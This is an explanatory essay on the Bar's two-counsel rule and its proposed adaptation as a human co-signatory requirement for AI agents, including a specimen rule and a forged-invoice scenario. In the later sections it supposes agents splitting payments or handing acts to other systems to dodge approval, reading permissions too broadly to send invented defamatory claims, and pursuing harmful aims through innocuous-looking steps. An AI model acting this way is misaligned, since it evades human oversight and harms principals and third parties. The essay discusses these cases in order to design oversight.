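# The two-counsel rule at the Bar as a model for requiring a human co-signatory on AI agents

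## What the two-counsel rule required

Under the two-counsel rule of the Bar in England and Wales, a King's or Queen's Counsel, the senior rank of barrister, could not appear in court or draft most court documents without a junior barrister. A junior could take a case alone, so the rule restricted only the more eminent lawyer, who charged more and whom the judges heard first. The rule ended in England in 1977. Bars elsewhere in the Commonwealth had similar rules, and India still has one with the force of law.

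That feature makes the rule a possible model for governing artificial intelligence. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as giving answers. It might make payments, file documents, send commands to machinery or write prescriptions. Anyone who uses a capable agent has to decide which actions it may take alone. One option is a pairing rule, which lets certain agents do certain tasks only with a co-signatory, a second party who must approve the action before it takes effect. Under such a rule, a hospital's AI agent might write a prescription, but the pharmacy would receive it only after a doctor had approved it. Most people imagine the co-signatory as a human, but it could also be a second AI system, and the two would then form a machine pair.

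### Silks and juniors

England divides its lawyers into solicitors and barristers. Solicitors deal with clients and prepare cases. Barristers argue cases in court and write specialist opinions, and by tradition they took their work from solicitors and never directly from the public. Scotland has the same division, but calls its barristers advocates.

Barristers also hold different ranks. The monarch appoints some of them King's Counsel, or Queen's Counsel when the monarch is a woman. Lawyers call them silks, after their silk gowns, and call the promotion "taking silk". A silk who directs a case is its leading counsel. Barristers who are not silks are juniors, though they need not be young or inexperienced. Most barristers never take silk, and many juniors are middle-aged. In London around 1910, some strong advocates stayed juniors all their lives and appeared behind much younger leaders.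 The two-counsel rule therefore sometimes paired a silk with a junior who had spent longer in court.

The senior rank has always been small. The law list of 1775 named 165 members of the Bar, of whom 14 were King's Counsel (silks). England had 70 silks in 1839 and 404 in practice in 1978. In 2010 they made up roughly the same share of the Bar as in 1775.

### The burdens of the rank

The need for a junior was one of several restrictions on silks. A silk could not appear in court or draft pleadings (the documents in which each side sets out its claim or defence) without a junior. Silks appeared in the lower courts and in judges' chambers, where judges heard procedural applications, only in unusual circumstances. They had to have their own chambers in London. They also needed a licence to appear against the Crown. The Crown brings most prosecutions, so until 1920 a silk needed this licence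 to defend in a criminal trial in England and Wales, although the Crown generally granted it as a formality.

The licence dates from the beginnings of the rank. In about 1594 Elizabeth I retained Francis Bacon for the Crown or, according to Hearsay, the journal of the Bar Association of Queensland, at least ensured that nobody could use him against it. The requirement of a junior has no such obvious connection with royal service. It looks more like a division of labour within the profession, in which juniors handled the paperwork and smaller hearings while leaders conducted the heavy trials.

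Until late in the nineteenth century, the Crown could grant a barrister a patent of precedence, which ranked him with the King's Counsel but left him free of their restrictions. He could act against the Crown and keep a seat in the House of Commons, which a King's Counsel at one time had to give up. Thomas Erskine, Henry Brougham and Daniel O'Connell all held such patents. O'Connell was the best-paid barrister in Ireland, but he remained a junior for thirty years because, as a Roman Catholic, he refused the oath required of a King's Counsel. He received his patent in 1831. The restrictions thus came with the office of King's Counsel, and an equally able advocate who held a patent or never applied for the office was free of them.

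By the 1970s the requirement of a junior had three parts, which a minister summarised in Parliament from an inquiry by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, then Britain's competition regulator (Hansard, 1976). A Queen's Counsel could not appear in a court of law without a junior. With certain exceptions, a Queen's Counsel could draft documents only together with a junior. If a solicitor sent the papers to a Queen's Counsel and a junior at the same time, the Queen's Counsel could advise only in consultation with the junior. Scotland's version was looser in one respect, since senior counsel there could appear alone in criminal courts. They still needed a junior to appear in civil courts, and to draw up or revise pleadings in any court.

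### The Queensland wording

The clearest surviving text of the rule comes from Queensland, where the Bar kept it until September 1991. *The Re-introduction of the "Two Counsel" Rule*, a legal opinion by the barristers David Jackson QC and Peter Franco published in Hearsay, reproduces the rule in full as rule 15.2.

Clause (a), the general ban, prohibited silks from appearing without a junior at any judicial or quasi-judicial hearing, regardless of the sum at stake, the difficulty of the case or the silk's experience. Quasi-judicial hearings are held by bodies, such as tribunals, that decide disputes or impose penalties but are not courts.

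Clause (b) lists five situations in which a silk could accept instructions to appear alone:

- a hearing before a private or domestic tribunal, meaning a body that an association or a contract sets up for its own disputes;
- submissions on a plea of guilty, in any court;
- a hearing at which the law allowed each party only one counsel;
- a hearing before a tribunal for defence force discipline;
- a hearing before a disciplinary tribunal for horse racing, trotting or greyhound racing.

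These exceptions depend on the type of hearing, regardless of how easy the particular case is. A silk with one short point of law to argue in an appeal court still needed a junior, while a silk defending a jockey before the racing authorities did not. The exception for guilty pleas is the odd one, because the sentence that follows can be severe. Presumably the drafters included it because a plea removes most of the disputed evidence, and therefore much of the work that two barristers would share.

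Clause (c) protected a silk's freedom to insist on a junior even where the two-counsel rule did not require one. This mattered because the "cab-rank" rule requires barristers to accept any case in their field if they are free and the fee is acceptable. Without clause (c), a solicitor might have argued that a silk had to take an exempt case alone.

Under clause (d), even in the five exempt situations, a silk "must decline to appear alone" if the client's interests required a junior as well. But a silk who thought an ordinary trial simple enough for one barrister could not act on that opinion. This design was cautious and expensive because it let the lawyer who knew the case best add a junior but not do without one.

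Clause (e) deals with work on paper and distinguishes contentious from non-contentious documents. Without a junior, silks were not to settle pleadings (put them into final form) or draft other litigation documents that juniors normally drafted. They could advise alone in any matter and draft non-contentious documents alone, such as contracts or wills. If the client's interests called for a junior on such work, the silk "may decline" it, whereas clause (d) uses "must". Jackson and Franco do not discuss the difference. One plausible reason is that a client can take a written opinion to someone else before acting on it, whereas an advocate's mistake in front of a judge is much harder to undo.

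Queensland's rule on advice was therefore more permissive than England's, which required a silk who received papers alongside a junior to consult the junior. When the Queensland Bar replaced its rule in 1991, it dropped the general ban and extended the duty in clause (d) to all cases. A silk could then accept any matter alone, but had to refuse if the client's interests required more than one counsel.

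### Etiquette and law

Nobody seems to have recorded when the rule began. The part about pleadings goes back at least to the middle of the nineteenth century, when it covered both the serjeants-at-law, an older order of senior advocates, and the King's Counsel who gradually displaced them. *Fees payable to Junior Counsel*, published in the Solicitors' Journal in 1913, treated the ban on appearing alone as settled but criticised its effect on clients' bills. It called the ban a rule of etiquette and noted an exception for Government inquiries, where ordinary Bar etiquette did not apply.

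Etiquette here means a standard that barristers set for themselves, which made it no less effective. The Monopolies and Mergers Commission found in 1976 that all barristers in England and Wales observed the restrictions, so a client who wanted a silk alone could not find one who would agree. In New South Wales the requirement was also set by the profession, but it rested on several written rules of the Bar Association, according to the New South Wales Law Reform Commission's *First Report on the Legal Profession* (1982).

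The effect of such a rule depends on the other rules around it. In 2007 the Bar Association of Queensland asked Jackson and Franco how it might bring back the two-counsel rule. By then a statute had made the state's code of conduct for barristers binding, and the code included the cab-rank duty to accept briefs. Jackson and Franco advised that a regulation of the association alone would probably have no effect against that duty. It would also not cover silks from other states who were not members, giving them an advantage over the members who complied. They concluded that the association could lawfully restore the rule only by amending the code.

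India imposed the requirement by law. The Supreme Court's rules, which the court makes under the constitution, forbid a senior advocate (the Indian equivalent of a silk) to appear there without an advocate-on-record, a lawyer on a special register. Only an advocate-on-record may file documents for a party. In any other Indian court or tribunal, a senior advocate needs a junior. In *Supreme Court Bar Association versus State of Uttar Pradesh*, Justice Trivedi (2025) treated this requirement as mandatory, but complained that the court had noticed many cases in which the advocate-on-record merely lends a name, takes no further part, and is seldom in court beside the senior advocate.

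Nigeria has a narrower rule. As TheNigeriaLawyer reproduces it, a Senior Advocate may not appear in a civil case before a superior court without a junior or another Senior Advocate.

### What the restrictions did

Lawyers usually credit the restrictions with three effects, the first of which was to make taking silk a risk for the barrister. A successful junior lived on a steady supply of pleadings, opinions and small hearings, together with well-paid appearances behind leaders. A new silk lost much of this work immediately and had to hope that solicitors would send enough large cases to replace it. Some regretted taking silk. In 1982 R. D. Conacher, a member of the New South Wales Law Reform Commission who dissented from parts of its report, listed the practical consequences of the rank as "risk of failure, limitation of work and higher fees", and thought these set it apart from a mere honour.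 In Canada the title came without these restrictions. The Advocate, a Canadian lawyers' magazine, reprints a newspaper letter of September 1928 about the lavish appointment of King's Counsel, whose writer proposed adopting the English restrictions and expected the demand for silk to fall as a result.

However, the rule against drafting was partly a relief for barristers with a strong reputation in court. The New South Wales commissioners observed that many juniors found paperwork laborious and less well paid than advocacy, and that some applied for silk to be rid of it.

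The second effect was that solicitors had a reason to keep silks for weightier disputes, because hiring one meant paying two barristers. James Merralls, a barrister who took part in an oral history for the Victorian Bar, described silks as prepared to do only cases that merited two counsel. An article in Hearsay (2007) likewise says that before abolition silks appeared only in "genuine two counsel cases". Both are recollections by people who admired the system, and neither includes a count of cases. The Solicitors' Journal, written for the lawyers who had to explain the bill, said in 1913 that the client who secured an expensive leader had to pay for a junior "whom he often does not require at all". The two accounts are partly compatible, since a high price would keep silks out of small cases but would not ensure that every case important enough for a silk had work for two people.

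The third effect was to protect juniors' income. A client who hired a leader also had to hire a junior, who had to be present and take part in the drafting. Jackson and Franco said the proposal to restore the rule in Queensland might well be seen as intended to keep silks from competing with juniors for single-counsel work. Supporters gave the more public-spirited explanation that the rule trained juniors by putting them beside experienced leaders, and it could have done both.

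### Who directed the case

The leader made the decisions for the pair. The junior followed the leader in argument and could not depart from the leader's approach to the issues, a convention that has outlived the two-counsel rule. The two could disagree, sometimes during a hearing. In Hearsay's *Working with Senior Counsel*, a discussion among Queensland barristers, Phil Morrison QC advised juniors to keep such disagreements out of the court's sight, and said that in practice senior counsel would mostly settle them.

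The junior still had plenty to do. In an English civil trial of about 1910, the junior began by briefly stating what the action was about. The leader then opened the case at length and often left for another trial. The junior called and examined the witnesses, and the leader came back to cross-examine an important witness or make the closing speech. If the leader failed to return, the junior carried on alone, because the court did not wait. A busy leader could have several trials running at once this way, with the junior in each one standing in for long stretches.

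The junior had no veto. Rule 15.2 required a junior to take part but did not make the silk's submissions depend on the junior's agreement. Under a pairing rule, a co-signatory does have a veto, because the agent's action waits for approval. The closest equivalent in the Bar's rules comes from India, and it concerns the client's wishes more than the quality of the argument. A senior advocate there may not take instructions directly from a client, so the rules of the Bar Council of India (1975) allow the senior to concede a point or give an undertaking during argument "on instructions from the junior Advocate".

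## Why the rule was abolished

British competition authorities began questioning the professions' rules several years before they examined the two-counsel rule. In October 1970 the Monopolies Commission, later the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, reported on restrictive practices across the professions. It doubted that the professions could justify all of those practices, according to Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament. It asked the professions to review their own rules and proposed that the government refer particular services to it in quick succession.

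From 1970, Scotland's Bar, the Faculty of Advocates, let senior counsel appear alone in criminal cases, but the English Bar kept its rule. The Director General of Fair Trading then referred the rule in both countries to the Commission. In the Commons in February 1976, the MP Jo Grimond said it was a pity that the Scottish Bar had not held its own inquiry, and asked whether either country needed "so many layers of lawyers" (Hansard, 1976).

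The Commission published two reports that July, *Barristers' Services* on England and Wales and *Advocates' Services* on Scotland. Within five weeks it published seven more, about restrictions on advertising by lawyers, stockbrokers, vets and accountants. *Competition Commission*, in Grace's Guide, lists them all. The two-counsel rule was one target in a wider campaign against rules that professions had made for themselves.

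### The findings of 1976

The Commission found a "monopoly situation" at both Bars. It meant that all the sellers in this market conducted their affairs in a way that restricted competition, not that there was only one seller. Because every silk kept to the rule, none could compete with other silks, or with a junior who was free to work alone, by offering to do a case alone for less than the price of a pair.

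The Commission then concluded that the restriction harmed the public. The minister John Fraser summarised the reasons in Hansard (1976). The rule sometimes caused litigants unnecessary expense and wasted juniors' time. It could also delay court appearances, presumably because two barristers had to be free on the same day, and it reduced clients' choice. Although the rule protected juniors' income, a junior with nothing to do at a hearing was being paid for time that another client might have used.

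The Commission found only that the second barrister was superfluous "on occasions". It did not need to find that this was usually so, because it objected to forcing clients to hire one. If a junior improved most heavy cases, most clients with heavy cases could still hire one after the rule was abolished, and the others would save the money. A defender of the rule therefore had to show both that juniors were valuable and that clients left to choose would too often choose wrongly.

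The Commission recommended ending every provision that stopped a silk from acting alone. Instead, the client, the solicitor and counsel should discuss whether each case needed a junior. The Commission saw no need for new rules, but it wanted two general understandings. The first was that a silk should be able to ask for a junior at any stage, to concentrate on the harder parts of the case. The second was that juniors should ordinarily handle the Scottish pleadings and, in England, the work between the issue of a writ and the hearing, though a silk could do this work where that was desirable. The government accepted the recommendation and asked the Director General to settle the details with the two Bars.

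### Training, rank and the cab-rank rule

The Commission considered three possible harms from abolition. Juniors might lose training, the distinction between silks and juniors might break down, and the cab-rank rule might force silks into cases they should not take alone. The Commission rejected all three, although Fraser gave Parliament its conclusions without its reasoning.

It concluded that abolition would not significantly affect juniors' training opportunities. This is plausible if, as it also expected, juniors kept most of the preparatory work and silks went on asking for them in difficult cases. The conclusion would be less plausible if clients began hiring fewer juniors to save money.

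The argument about rank had more passionate supporters. In the Victorian Bar's *Four Judges and a Silk Part 10*, a group of senior Australian lawyers defended the rule that had applied when they took silk. Merralls said that without it the rank would go to people who were "really juniors who are receiving slightly higher fees". Clive Tadgell thought this devalued the rank. Bill Ormiston, who took silk in 1975, said the rule discouraged weak applicants because a new silk had to find clients willing to pay both a higher fee and a junior's fee of two thirds that amount. A silk who charged $900 therefore cost the client $1,500. Some who misjudged their prospects needed help from the Barristers Benevolent Fund. Ormiston and another new silk spent part of their first Easter wondering whether they had made a mistake.

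This explains fairly convincingly why the title carried weight. A barrister who risked a good practice to become a silk was probably confident of attracting large cases. But the client had to pay for a second barrister to keep that signal reliable, and there are other ways to select silks. *The Bar* (Morgan, 2025) describes how an applicant in England today lists twelve significant cases and names a judge, a practitioner and a client who can assess the work in each. The applicant also pays a substantial fee. Competition for the title remained severe without the two-counsel rule. *Looking at silk* (Megarry, 1999) reports that 69 of 553 applicants succeeded in 1999.

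A more technical objection concerned the cab-rank rule, the duty to accept suitable cases. The two-counsel rule had given silks a reason to refuse a brief to appear alone. Without it, a client might insist that a silk conduct a heavy trial without help, or take a small case that belonged with a junior. The Commission thought the cab-rank rule unlikely to have this effect. The Bars that repealed the two-counsel rule in Scotland, Queensland and Hong Kong were less confident, and each gave silks an express right to refuse such briefs.

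None of these three defences depends on the junior catching the silk's mistakes. The Bar may have made that argument to the Commission, but Fraser's summary does not include it. The closest point in the summary is that a junior frees the silk for harder work, a benefit of dividing labour that a client can buy voluntarily.

### Repeal in Scotland, Queensland and Hong Kong

By May 1977, Scotland's Faculty of Advocates had passed a resolution letting senior counsel appear without a junior in civil courts, as they already could in criminal ones. Under the terms Fraser reported in Hansard (1977), a solicitor who wanted senior counsel alone had to ask in good time whether he would accept the case on that basis. In deciding, senior counsel could consider the case, his personal circumstances and his other commitments. A busy advocate could therefore insist on a junior for his own convenience as well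 as the client's benefit.

The Scottish repeal was also incomplete. Senior counsel could now draft pleadings alone, but only if the pleadings were incidental to a court appearance they were making alone. The Director General and the Faculty agreed to review the arrangements after two years.

At a special general meeting on 17 September 1991, Queensland's Bar replaced its general ban with the narrower duty to refuse. It kept the old assurance that nothing obliged a silk to act without a junior. The state's later code of conduct had no equivalent of the new rule, but it forbade barristers to insist that the client hire any other *particular* lawyer, so a silk could not make hiring a favourite junior a condition of taking the case.

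Some Queensland barristers wanted the old rule back in 2007, when their association was reviewing how it chose silks. That June, Hearsay listed members' suggestions, which included restoring the rule, appointing everyone of good character after twenty years in practice, and abolishing the rank. A minority report argued that the two-counsel rule would correct the marketing advantage that silks gained over their peers. That argument concerned fairness among barristers, which might reasonably not have mattered to a client. The association also considered a softer version, in which it would merely expect new silks to appear with a junior unless the circumstances were exceptional.

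Jackson and Franco, in their opinion in Hearsay, also had to decide whether a restored rule would break Australian competition law. They tested it against three prohibitions:

- Competitors may not agree to withhold services from particular people or classes of people. A two-counsel rule would withhold a silk's solo services from everybody alike, so Jackson and Franco thought it fell outside this ban.
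- A seller may not refuse to supply a customer who will not also buy from another specified person, a practice called third-line forcing. The rule would make the client hire some junior, but any junior would do, and juniors made up most of the Bar.
- Competitors may not make an arrangement that substantially lessens competition. This was the difficult one. Keeping silks out of single-counsel cases plainly lessens competition for those cases. Jackson and Franco measured the effect across the whole Queensland market for specialist advocacy, where silks were a minority, and judged that it would not be substantial.

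They called part of their reasoning on the last point contestable and warned that their conclusions rested on personal experience rather than evidence. With those caveats, they advised that the rule would be lawful.

This is compatible with the British finding because the tests were different. The Commission asked whether the rule restricted competition and whether it harmed the public interest, and moderate harm was enough. The Australian test that Jackson and Franco found most difficult required a substantial effect on a whole market. They expressly left open whether the effect on competition would be harmful. A compulsory pairing can therefore be lawful even if it does more harm than good.

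In Hong Kong the government pressed for abolition, recommending it in an Attorney-General's consultation paper of March 1995. The Bar Association voted on the proposal at an extraordinary general meeting, probably later that year. The motion passed by 120 votes to 97, according to the South China Morning Post's *QCs retain right to a junior*. The association had about 600 members, so a little over a third voted. To secure a majority, the proposers kept a QC's right to refuse any case in which the client did not also brief a junior.

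The association's chairman, Gladys Li, said that members had acted in the public interest, but she did not expect much to change, because everything now depended on individual silks. Their right to refuse to work without a junior removes much of the benefit that repeal was meant to give clients. If most silks insist on a junior most of the time, the client pays for two barristers much as before. The client can now look for a silk who will work alone, but competition will determine how many do.

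### Silks after abolition

England and Wales had 372 practising silks in 1976. By March 1989 there were 601, according to the Attorney-General's answer in Hansard (1989). The increase fits the Commission's forecast that the two ranks would survive, since silk might have been expected to lose its appeal after abolition if the senior rank had depended on the rule. But numbers had also risen quickly under the rule, doubling from 181 in 1959 over the seventeen years before the Commission reported.

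The growth of the profession accounts for nearly all of the later increase in silks. The Attorney-General estimated that about 3,700 barristers were in practice in January 1976 (Hansard, 1976), so silks were 10 per cent of the Bar. Hansard (1989) recorded 5,343 practising juniors in October 1988. Adding the 601 silks gives a Bar of 5,944, of which silks were again 10 per cent. Over the period the Bar grew by about 61 per cent and the number of silks by about 62 per cent.

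The proportion of silks at the Bar has barely moved since. Megarry, a retired judge who had taken silk in 1956, put it at about one in ten throughout the twentieth century. Legal Futures' *Number of pupil barristers rebounds after Covid-related slump* reports 1,928 silks among 17,774 practitioners in December 2021, which is just under 11 per cent.

This supports the Commission less than it seems to. The Lord Chancellor chose the silks until the early 2000s and could hold the proportion steady however many people applied, so the figures don't show whether abolition encouraged weaker candidates, as the Victorian judges feared. They also don't show how silks worked. The rank could stay the same size while its members took more and more cases alone, which was Merralls's complaint.

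Nobody seems to have published a count of how often silks appear with juniors, which would be more useful. The indirect evidence suggests that pairs remained common and that solo silks became an accepted alternative. Jackson and Franco wrote in 2007 that in their experience many Queensland silks still appeared, advised and settled pleadings with a junior, sixteen years after the obligation ended. In England, the law reporters ICLR list a practice direction of January 1995 on legal-aid orders in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime. It covers orders for two or three counsel and for "Queen's Counsel alone", so a silk without a junior had become an ordinary option in publicly funded defence.

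In the UK Supreme Court, the junior is often present but silent. According to Cunningham and Eves in *Sharing the advocacy*, the court issued a note in March 2024 asking leading counsel to consider giving a speaking part to the junior appearing with them, and to confirm that they had done so. Regan (2024), in *The insider*, presented the note as good news for frustrated juniors. The note suggests that leading counsel there often appear with a junior, and that a second barrister can be in the room, at the client's expense, without taking much visible part in the argument.

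### The burden of proof

The dispute over the two-counsel rule was partly about who had the burden of proof. In 1982 the New South Wales Law Reform Commission said that the structure of the profession should not restrict how lawyers practise "unless the need to do so is clearly demonstrated". The Commission was writing mainly about the division between barristers and solicitors, but it identified a problem that applies to any compulsory pair. When rules fix who does what regardless of the case, the two lawyers may duplicate each other's work, or each may leave something undone.

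Bars saw the burden differently. The Hong Kong Bar Association's *Response on CPLS* (1995) complained that the government's paper promised to weigh cost and efficiency alongside quality, independence and justice, but offered no means of doing so. The complaint was fair. Unnecessary fees are easy to see on a bill, but a competition inquiry can easily undercount the benefit when a case goes better because a junior noticed something, since that leaves no obvious trace.

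The profession should still have to justify the rule when it makes the rule and its members collect the fees. *Competition in Professional Services* (2006), a report by Ireland's Competition Authority, described the conflict of interest in the Irish Bar Council, which was supposed to protect clients while also promoting the interests of the barristers it regulated. Irish juniors generally charged two thirds of the senior's fee whatever work they did, and the practice had continued for sixteen years after an earlier inquiry called it anti-competitive. A fee that doesn't depend on the work gives the client no reason to think the second lawyer is there to be useful.

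A pairing rule for AI agents could have similar beneficiaries. Doctors or accountants might propose that no agent act in their field unless one of their members signs. A company that sells agents might favour a rule that made its customers buy a supervising system too. Such proposals could still be right, but their proponents should have to show that the co-signatory improves results for the people the agent serves, and that those people would be less protected if the co-signatory were optional.

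The second condition may be easier to meet for AI agents than it was for silks. A litigant who declined a junior had a solicitor's advice and mostly bore the loss if the decision was wrong. A patient has no say in whether a hospital's agent writes prescriptions alone, and it is the patient who suffers an overdose when the hospital saves money by leaving out the doctor. Leaving the choice to whoever pays, as the Commission did in 1976, would give the patient no protection. This is a reason to make a co-signatory compulsory, but not to let the seller choose who it is. Jackson and Franco's distinction between *a* junior and a *particular* junior applies here. A hospital that must find a co-signatory should be free to use any competent one, including one with no connection to the company that supplied the agent.

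## Turning the rule into one for AI agents

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for AI agents based on the two-counsel rule. Barristers who compare AI to a member of their profession tend to compare it to a junior. *AI will not kill all the lawyers*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, calls AI a "digital junior" that can draft, research and propose arguments but needs supervision.

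The two-counsel rule restricted silks, not juniors, so a pairing rule that follows the Bar's model has to put the agent in the silk's place and the human in the junior's. The version below is new and untried, and the Bar is a poor model for it in one important respect.

### The junior did not supervise the silk

In their opinion in Hearsay, Jackson and Franco describe the junior's service as "assisting a senior counsel". A co-signatory on an AI agent would instead be there mainly to stop the agent from doing harm, and on many tasks the agent would be the more capable of the two. The Bar's experience is little evidence of whether a less able partner can restrain a more able one, since it was not the junior's job to restrain the senior.

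A human beside an agent could do any of three jobs, and a pairing rule has to specify which it requires.

A human assistant does part of the work. For example, a nurse might examine a patient and enter the findings before the agent chooses a drug. The nurse may point out a mistake, but the agent decides. This role is the closest to what a junior barrister did under the two-counsel rule.

A checker examines the action the agent proposes and can veto it. To do this, the checker needs time, information and enough knowledge to recognise a bad proposal.

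The third job is to answer for the act, which means accepting the consequences if it goes wrong. A person could in principle do this without understanding the act. India's advocates-on-record who merely lend their names come close to this. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* uses the term "liability sponge" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system that no operator could reliably have controlled.

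One doctor could examine the patient, review the prescription and take responsibility for it. The danger is that people will write a rule that requires only a signature, assuming that whoever signs will also check what they sign.

Htin borrows two forms of checking from a classification by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. In a "friction" role, the human deliberately slows the decision down. A judge might have to write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score, and then reconcile the two if they differ. In a "resilience" role, the human is a fail-safe for unusual cases, and the system has to flag cases that lie outside its training data. Resilience takes less time than friction, which slows every case, but it works only if the system identifies the unusual cases correctly.

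Htin also raises a serious objection to having a human checker at all. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor who has to verify its findings would need better than human eyesight.

That is right about the tumour, but in many tasks a co-signatory who could never do the agent's work may still know something that the agent does not. A finance manager who could not check ten thousand invoices in an hour can telephone a supplier. A family doctor may know that the patient stopped taking a drug last week. The user also knows best what they want, even when the agent is better at everything else. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, likewise has the human confirm that an operation matches the user's intent, the risk the user will accept and the business context.

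The signatory should therefore vouch for facts and wishes that they can establish, not for the agent's reasoning as a whole. If they can establish nothing useful, as with the invisible tumour, the hospital would do better to spend the money on testing the tool.

### Rank or task

The Bar's rule applied according to a barrister's rank. A similar rule for AI would require a human co-signatory for everything the most capable systems do and let other systems act without one. Its main advantage is that it would cover harmful acts that nobody thought to list. That would matter most if a very capable agent pursued a harmful aim through many steps that each looked harmless.

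However, an agent's capability is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat an agent as a combination of four things: the AI model; the "harness", which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and passwords; the environment in which it acts; and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. A rank trigger depends only on the model, but they note that "a weak model can be given broad credentials". They add that a laboratory system confined to approved procedures behind safety interlocks may deserve more trust than a more modest-looking agent with unrestricted access to networks and passwords. If the laboratory system used the stronger model, a rank trigger would restrict the wrong system.

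An agent's capability also varies by field, and a capable agent may not be reliable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), defines reliability as succeeding consistently across repeated trials, which a system can fail to do even if it often succeeds. The report finds agents strongest in software engineering, where tests expose errors quickly, and weaker in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the result. A single rank for all of an agent's work would hide these differences. The Bar had a mild form of the same problem, because a silk who had spent a career on tax held the same rank in a murder trial, but solicitors knew which silks suited which cases.

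The most serious weakness of a rank-based pairing rule is that companies could avoid it by using a weaker, unrestricted AI system to handle their payments. A client who avoided the two-counsel rule by hiring a junior alone still had a qualified barrister, whereas the company's payments would be handled by a system more likely to make mistakes, with no human co-signatory.

Developers might also keep a product just below the threshold, much as some strong advocates chose to remain juniors. There is no obvious place to set the threshold, either. Reid and colleagues describe agents' abilities as rising rapidly since late 2024, so a fixed level would soon cover most systems. A relative threshold, such as one covering the most capable tenth of systems (roughly the silks' share of the Bar), would exempt a system once enough better ones appeared, even though it could do as much harm as before.

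A task trigger avoids most of this by requiring a signature for certain acts, whichever system performs them, so switching to a weaker system doesn't remove the requirement. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, proposes that an agent describe its plan and obtain confirmation before any action that is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect a third party. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a narrower test that covers acts that create legal consequences, such as committing the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) to a transaction or acting on another organisation's data.

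The disadvantage is that somebody has to define the acts in advance. An agent could split one large payment into ten small ones, or change a supplier's bank details on Monday and pay an apparently routine invoice on Friday. It could also interpret a permission too broadly. *Acting with AI* gives the example of an agent that has permission to "send replies autonomously" and treats this as permission to invent and send defamatory allegations about somebody.

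A definition can also be too broad. Almost every email affects a third party, so requiring approval for any action that does would, read literally, leave someone approving emails all day. The list of actions that need a co-signature needs to be short enough that signatories can read what they sign.

For most purposes, the task is a better main trigger than rank. Foreseeable harms, such as a wrong payment or an overdose, depend more on what the agent is permitted to do than on how capable it is. A regulator could still use rank as a supplement, by lengthening the list of tasks for the few systems whose abilities are hardest to predict. Queensland's rule also used both, binding counsel by rank and making exceptions by type of hearing.

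### A specimen rule

The draft below borrows the structure of Queensland's rule 15.2, with a general ban, exceptions and a duty to decline. The clauses on signing are new, and the figures are only illustrations.

- **(a)** An AI agent must not carry out a listed act until a competent human co-signatory has approved it. The listed acts are paying or committing more than £50,000, prescribing medicine, filing a document with a court or public authority, sending machinery a command that could injure someone, and permanently deleting another person's records. The regulator may list further acts for the most capable agents.
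- **(b)** Acts that serve the same purpose within thirty days count as one act. An agent may not avoid this rule by passing an act to another system.
- **(c)** An agent may act alone to repeat a payment that a co-signatory has already approved, if the payee, account and amount are the same. It may also act alone to move money between accounts with the same owner, or to shut down machinery in an emergency.
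- **(d)** In any other case, and even under clause (c), the agent must stop and ask for a co-signatory if the interests of its principal, or of anyone the act could seriously harm, require one.
- **(e)** Nobody has to sign. A co-signatory must refuse if they lack the time, knowledge or information to make the statements in clause (f).
- **(f)** By signing, co-signatories state that they have seen the exact act proposed, that they have confirmed its essential facts from a source other than the agent, and that the principal wants it done.
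- **(g)** The record must show who signed, what they approved and which version of this rule applied. Approval lapses if any detail of the act changes.

The exceptions in clause (c), like Queensland's, depend on the type of act, so an agent cannot excuse itself because a case looks easy. Clause (d) keeps the one-way discretion of the Queensland rule, under which a silk could add a junior but not do without one. That discretion relied on the silk's professional judgement, and an agent's judgement of its own limits is less reliable. Reid and colleagues list frequent misstatement of confidence as a common fault of large language models, which most current agents run on. Clause (d) is therefore a useful extra, but the list in clause (a) has to cover the acts that matter most.

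This difference also affects how an organisation would enforce the rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* favours ordinary software, separate from the AI model, that applies fixed rules to what the agent tries to do. It contrasts this with a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to design agents that obey the law and refuse illegal instructions themselves. The specimen would need both approaches. A bank's software can compare an amount with £50,000 and reject an unsigned instruction, however persuasive the agent's reasons. It cannot easily determine whether somebody's interests require a second opinion, so clause (d) depends on the agent's own behaviour.

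Clause (g) follows *AgenticOS*, which proposes recording who confirmed an operation, what the confirmation covered and which version of the policy was in force. Without a recorded scope, an approval for one payment could be treated as approval for every later payment to the same supplier. *Acting with AI* argues that when an agent runs for weeks, a single permission given by the user at setup does little to control it afterwards.

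### An invoice for £180,000

Suppose a regular supplier sends a manufacturer's AI agent an invoice for £180,000 that gives a new bank account. The agent matches the invoice to an order and a delivery note, finds no discrepancy among the three documents and prepares the payment.

The amount is above £50,000, so clause (a) applies. The exception for repeat payments does not apply, because the account has changed. The agent sends the finance manager the payee, the amount and the account number. Before signing, the manager has to confirm the essential facts from a source other than the agent, so they call the supplier on the number in the original contract. The supplier has not changed its bank. The invoice was forged, and the manager refuses to sign.

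The agent's matching was correct, since the goods had arrived and the sum was due. The manager did not need to be better than the agent at reading invoices, because the telephone call supplied a fact that the documents could not.

A worse version of the same procedure would send a message to the manager's phone asking them to approve a £180,000 payment to a familiar supplier. The manager might well sign by pressing "approve", but could not honestly make the statements in clause (f), and clause (e) would require a refusal. The wording cannot make people follow it, but it does make clear what a careless signatory has failed to do.

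If the agent had split the invoice into four payments of £45,000, clause (b) would have added them together. If the company had used a cheap bookkeeping program instead of a leading AI model, the rule would still have applied, whereas a rank trigger would have let the payment through. But if the forged invoice had been for £40,000, only clause (d) could have applied, and the agent would have had to recognise for itself that a new account was suspicious. A better draft would make any change to a payee's bank details a listed act. Drafters will probably find many such gaps only after losing money through them.

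The second signature need not come from the company. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) sets out a payment system for agents in which an underwriter, a business that covers losses in return for a premium, can approve a transaction. The system releases the money only when this condition is true:

A ∧ (U ∨ H)

The customer's AI agent (A) must sign, and so must either the underwriter (U) or the human customer (H). A customer who orders without an agent needs only one signature, their own or the underwriter's. Using an agent therefore adds a signature, much as the two-counsel rule required a client who hired a silk to hire a second barrister.

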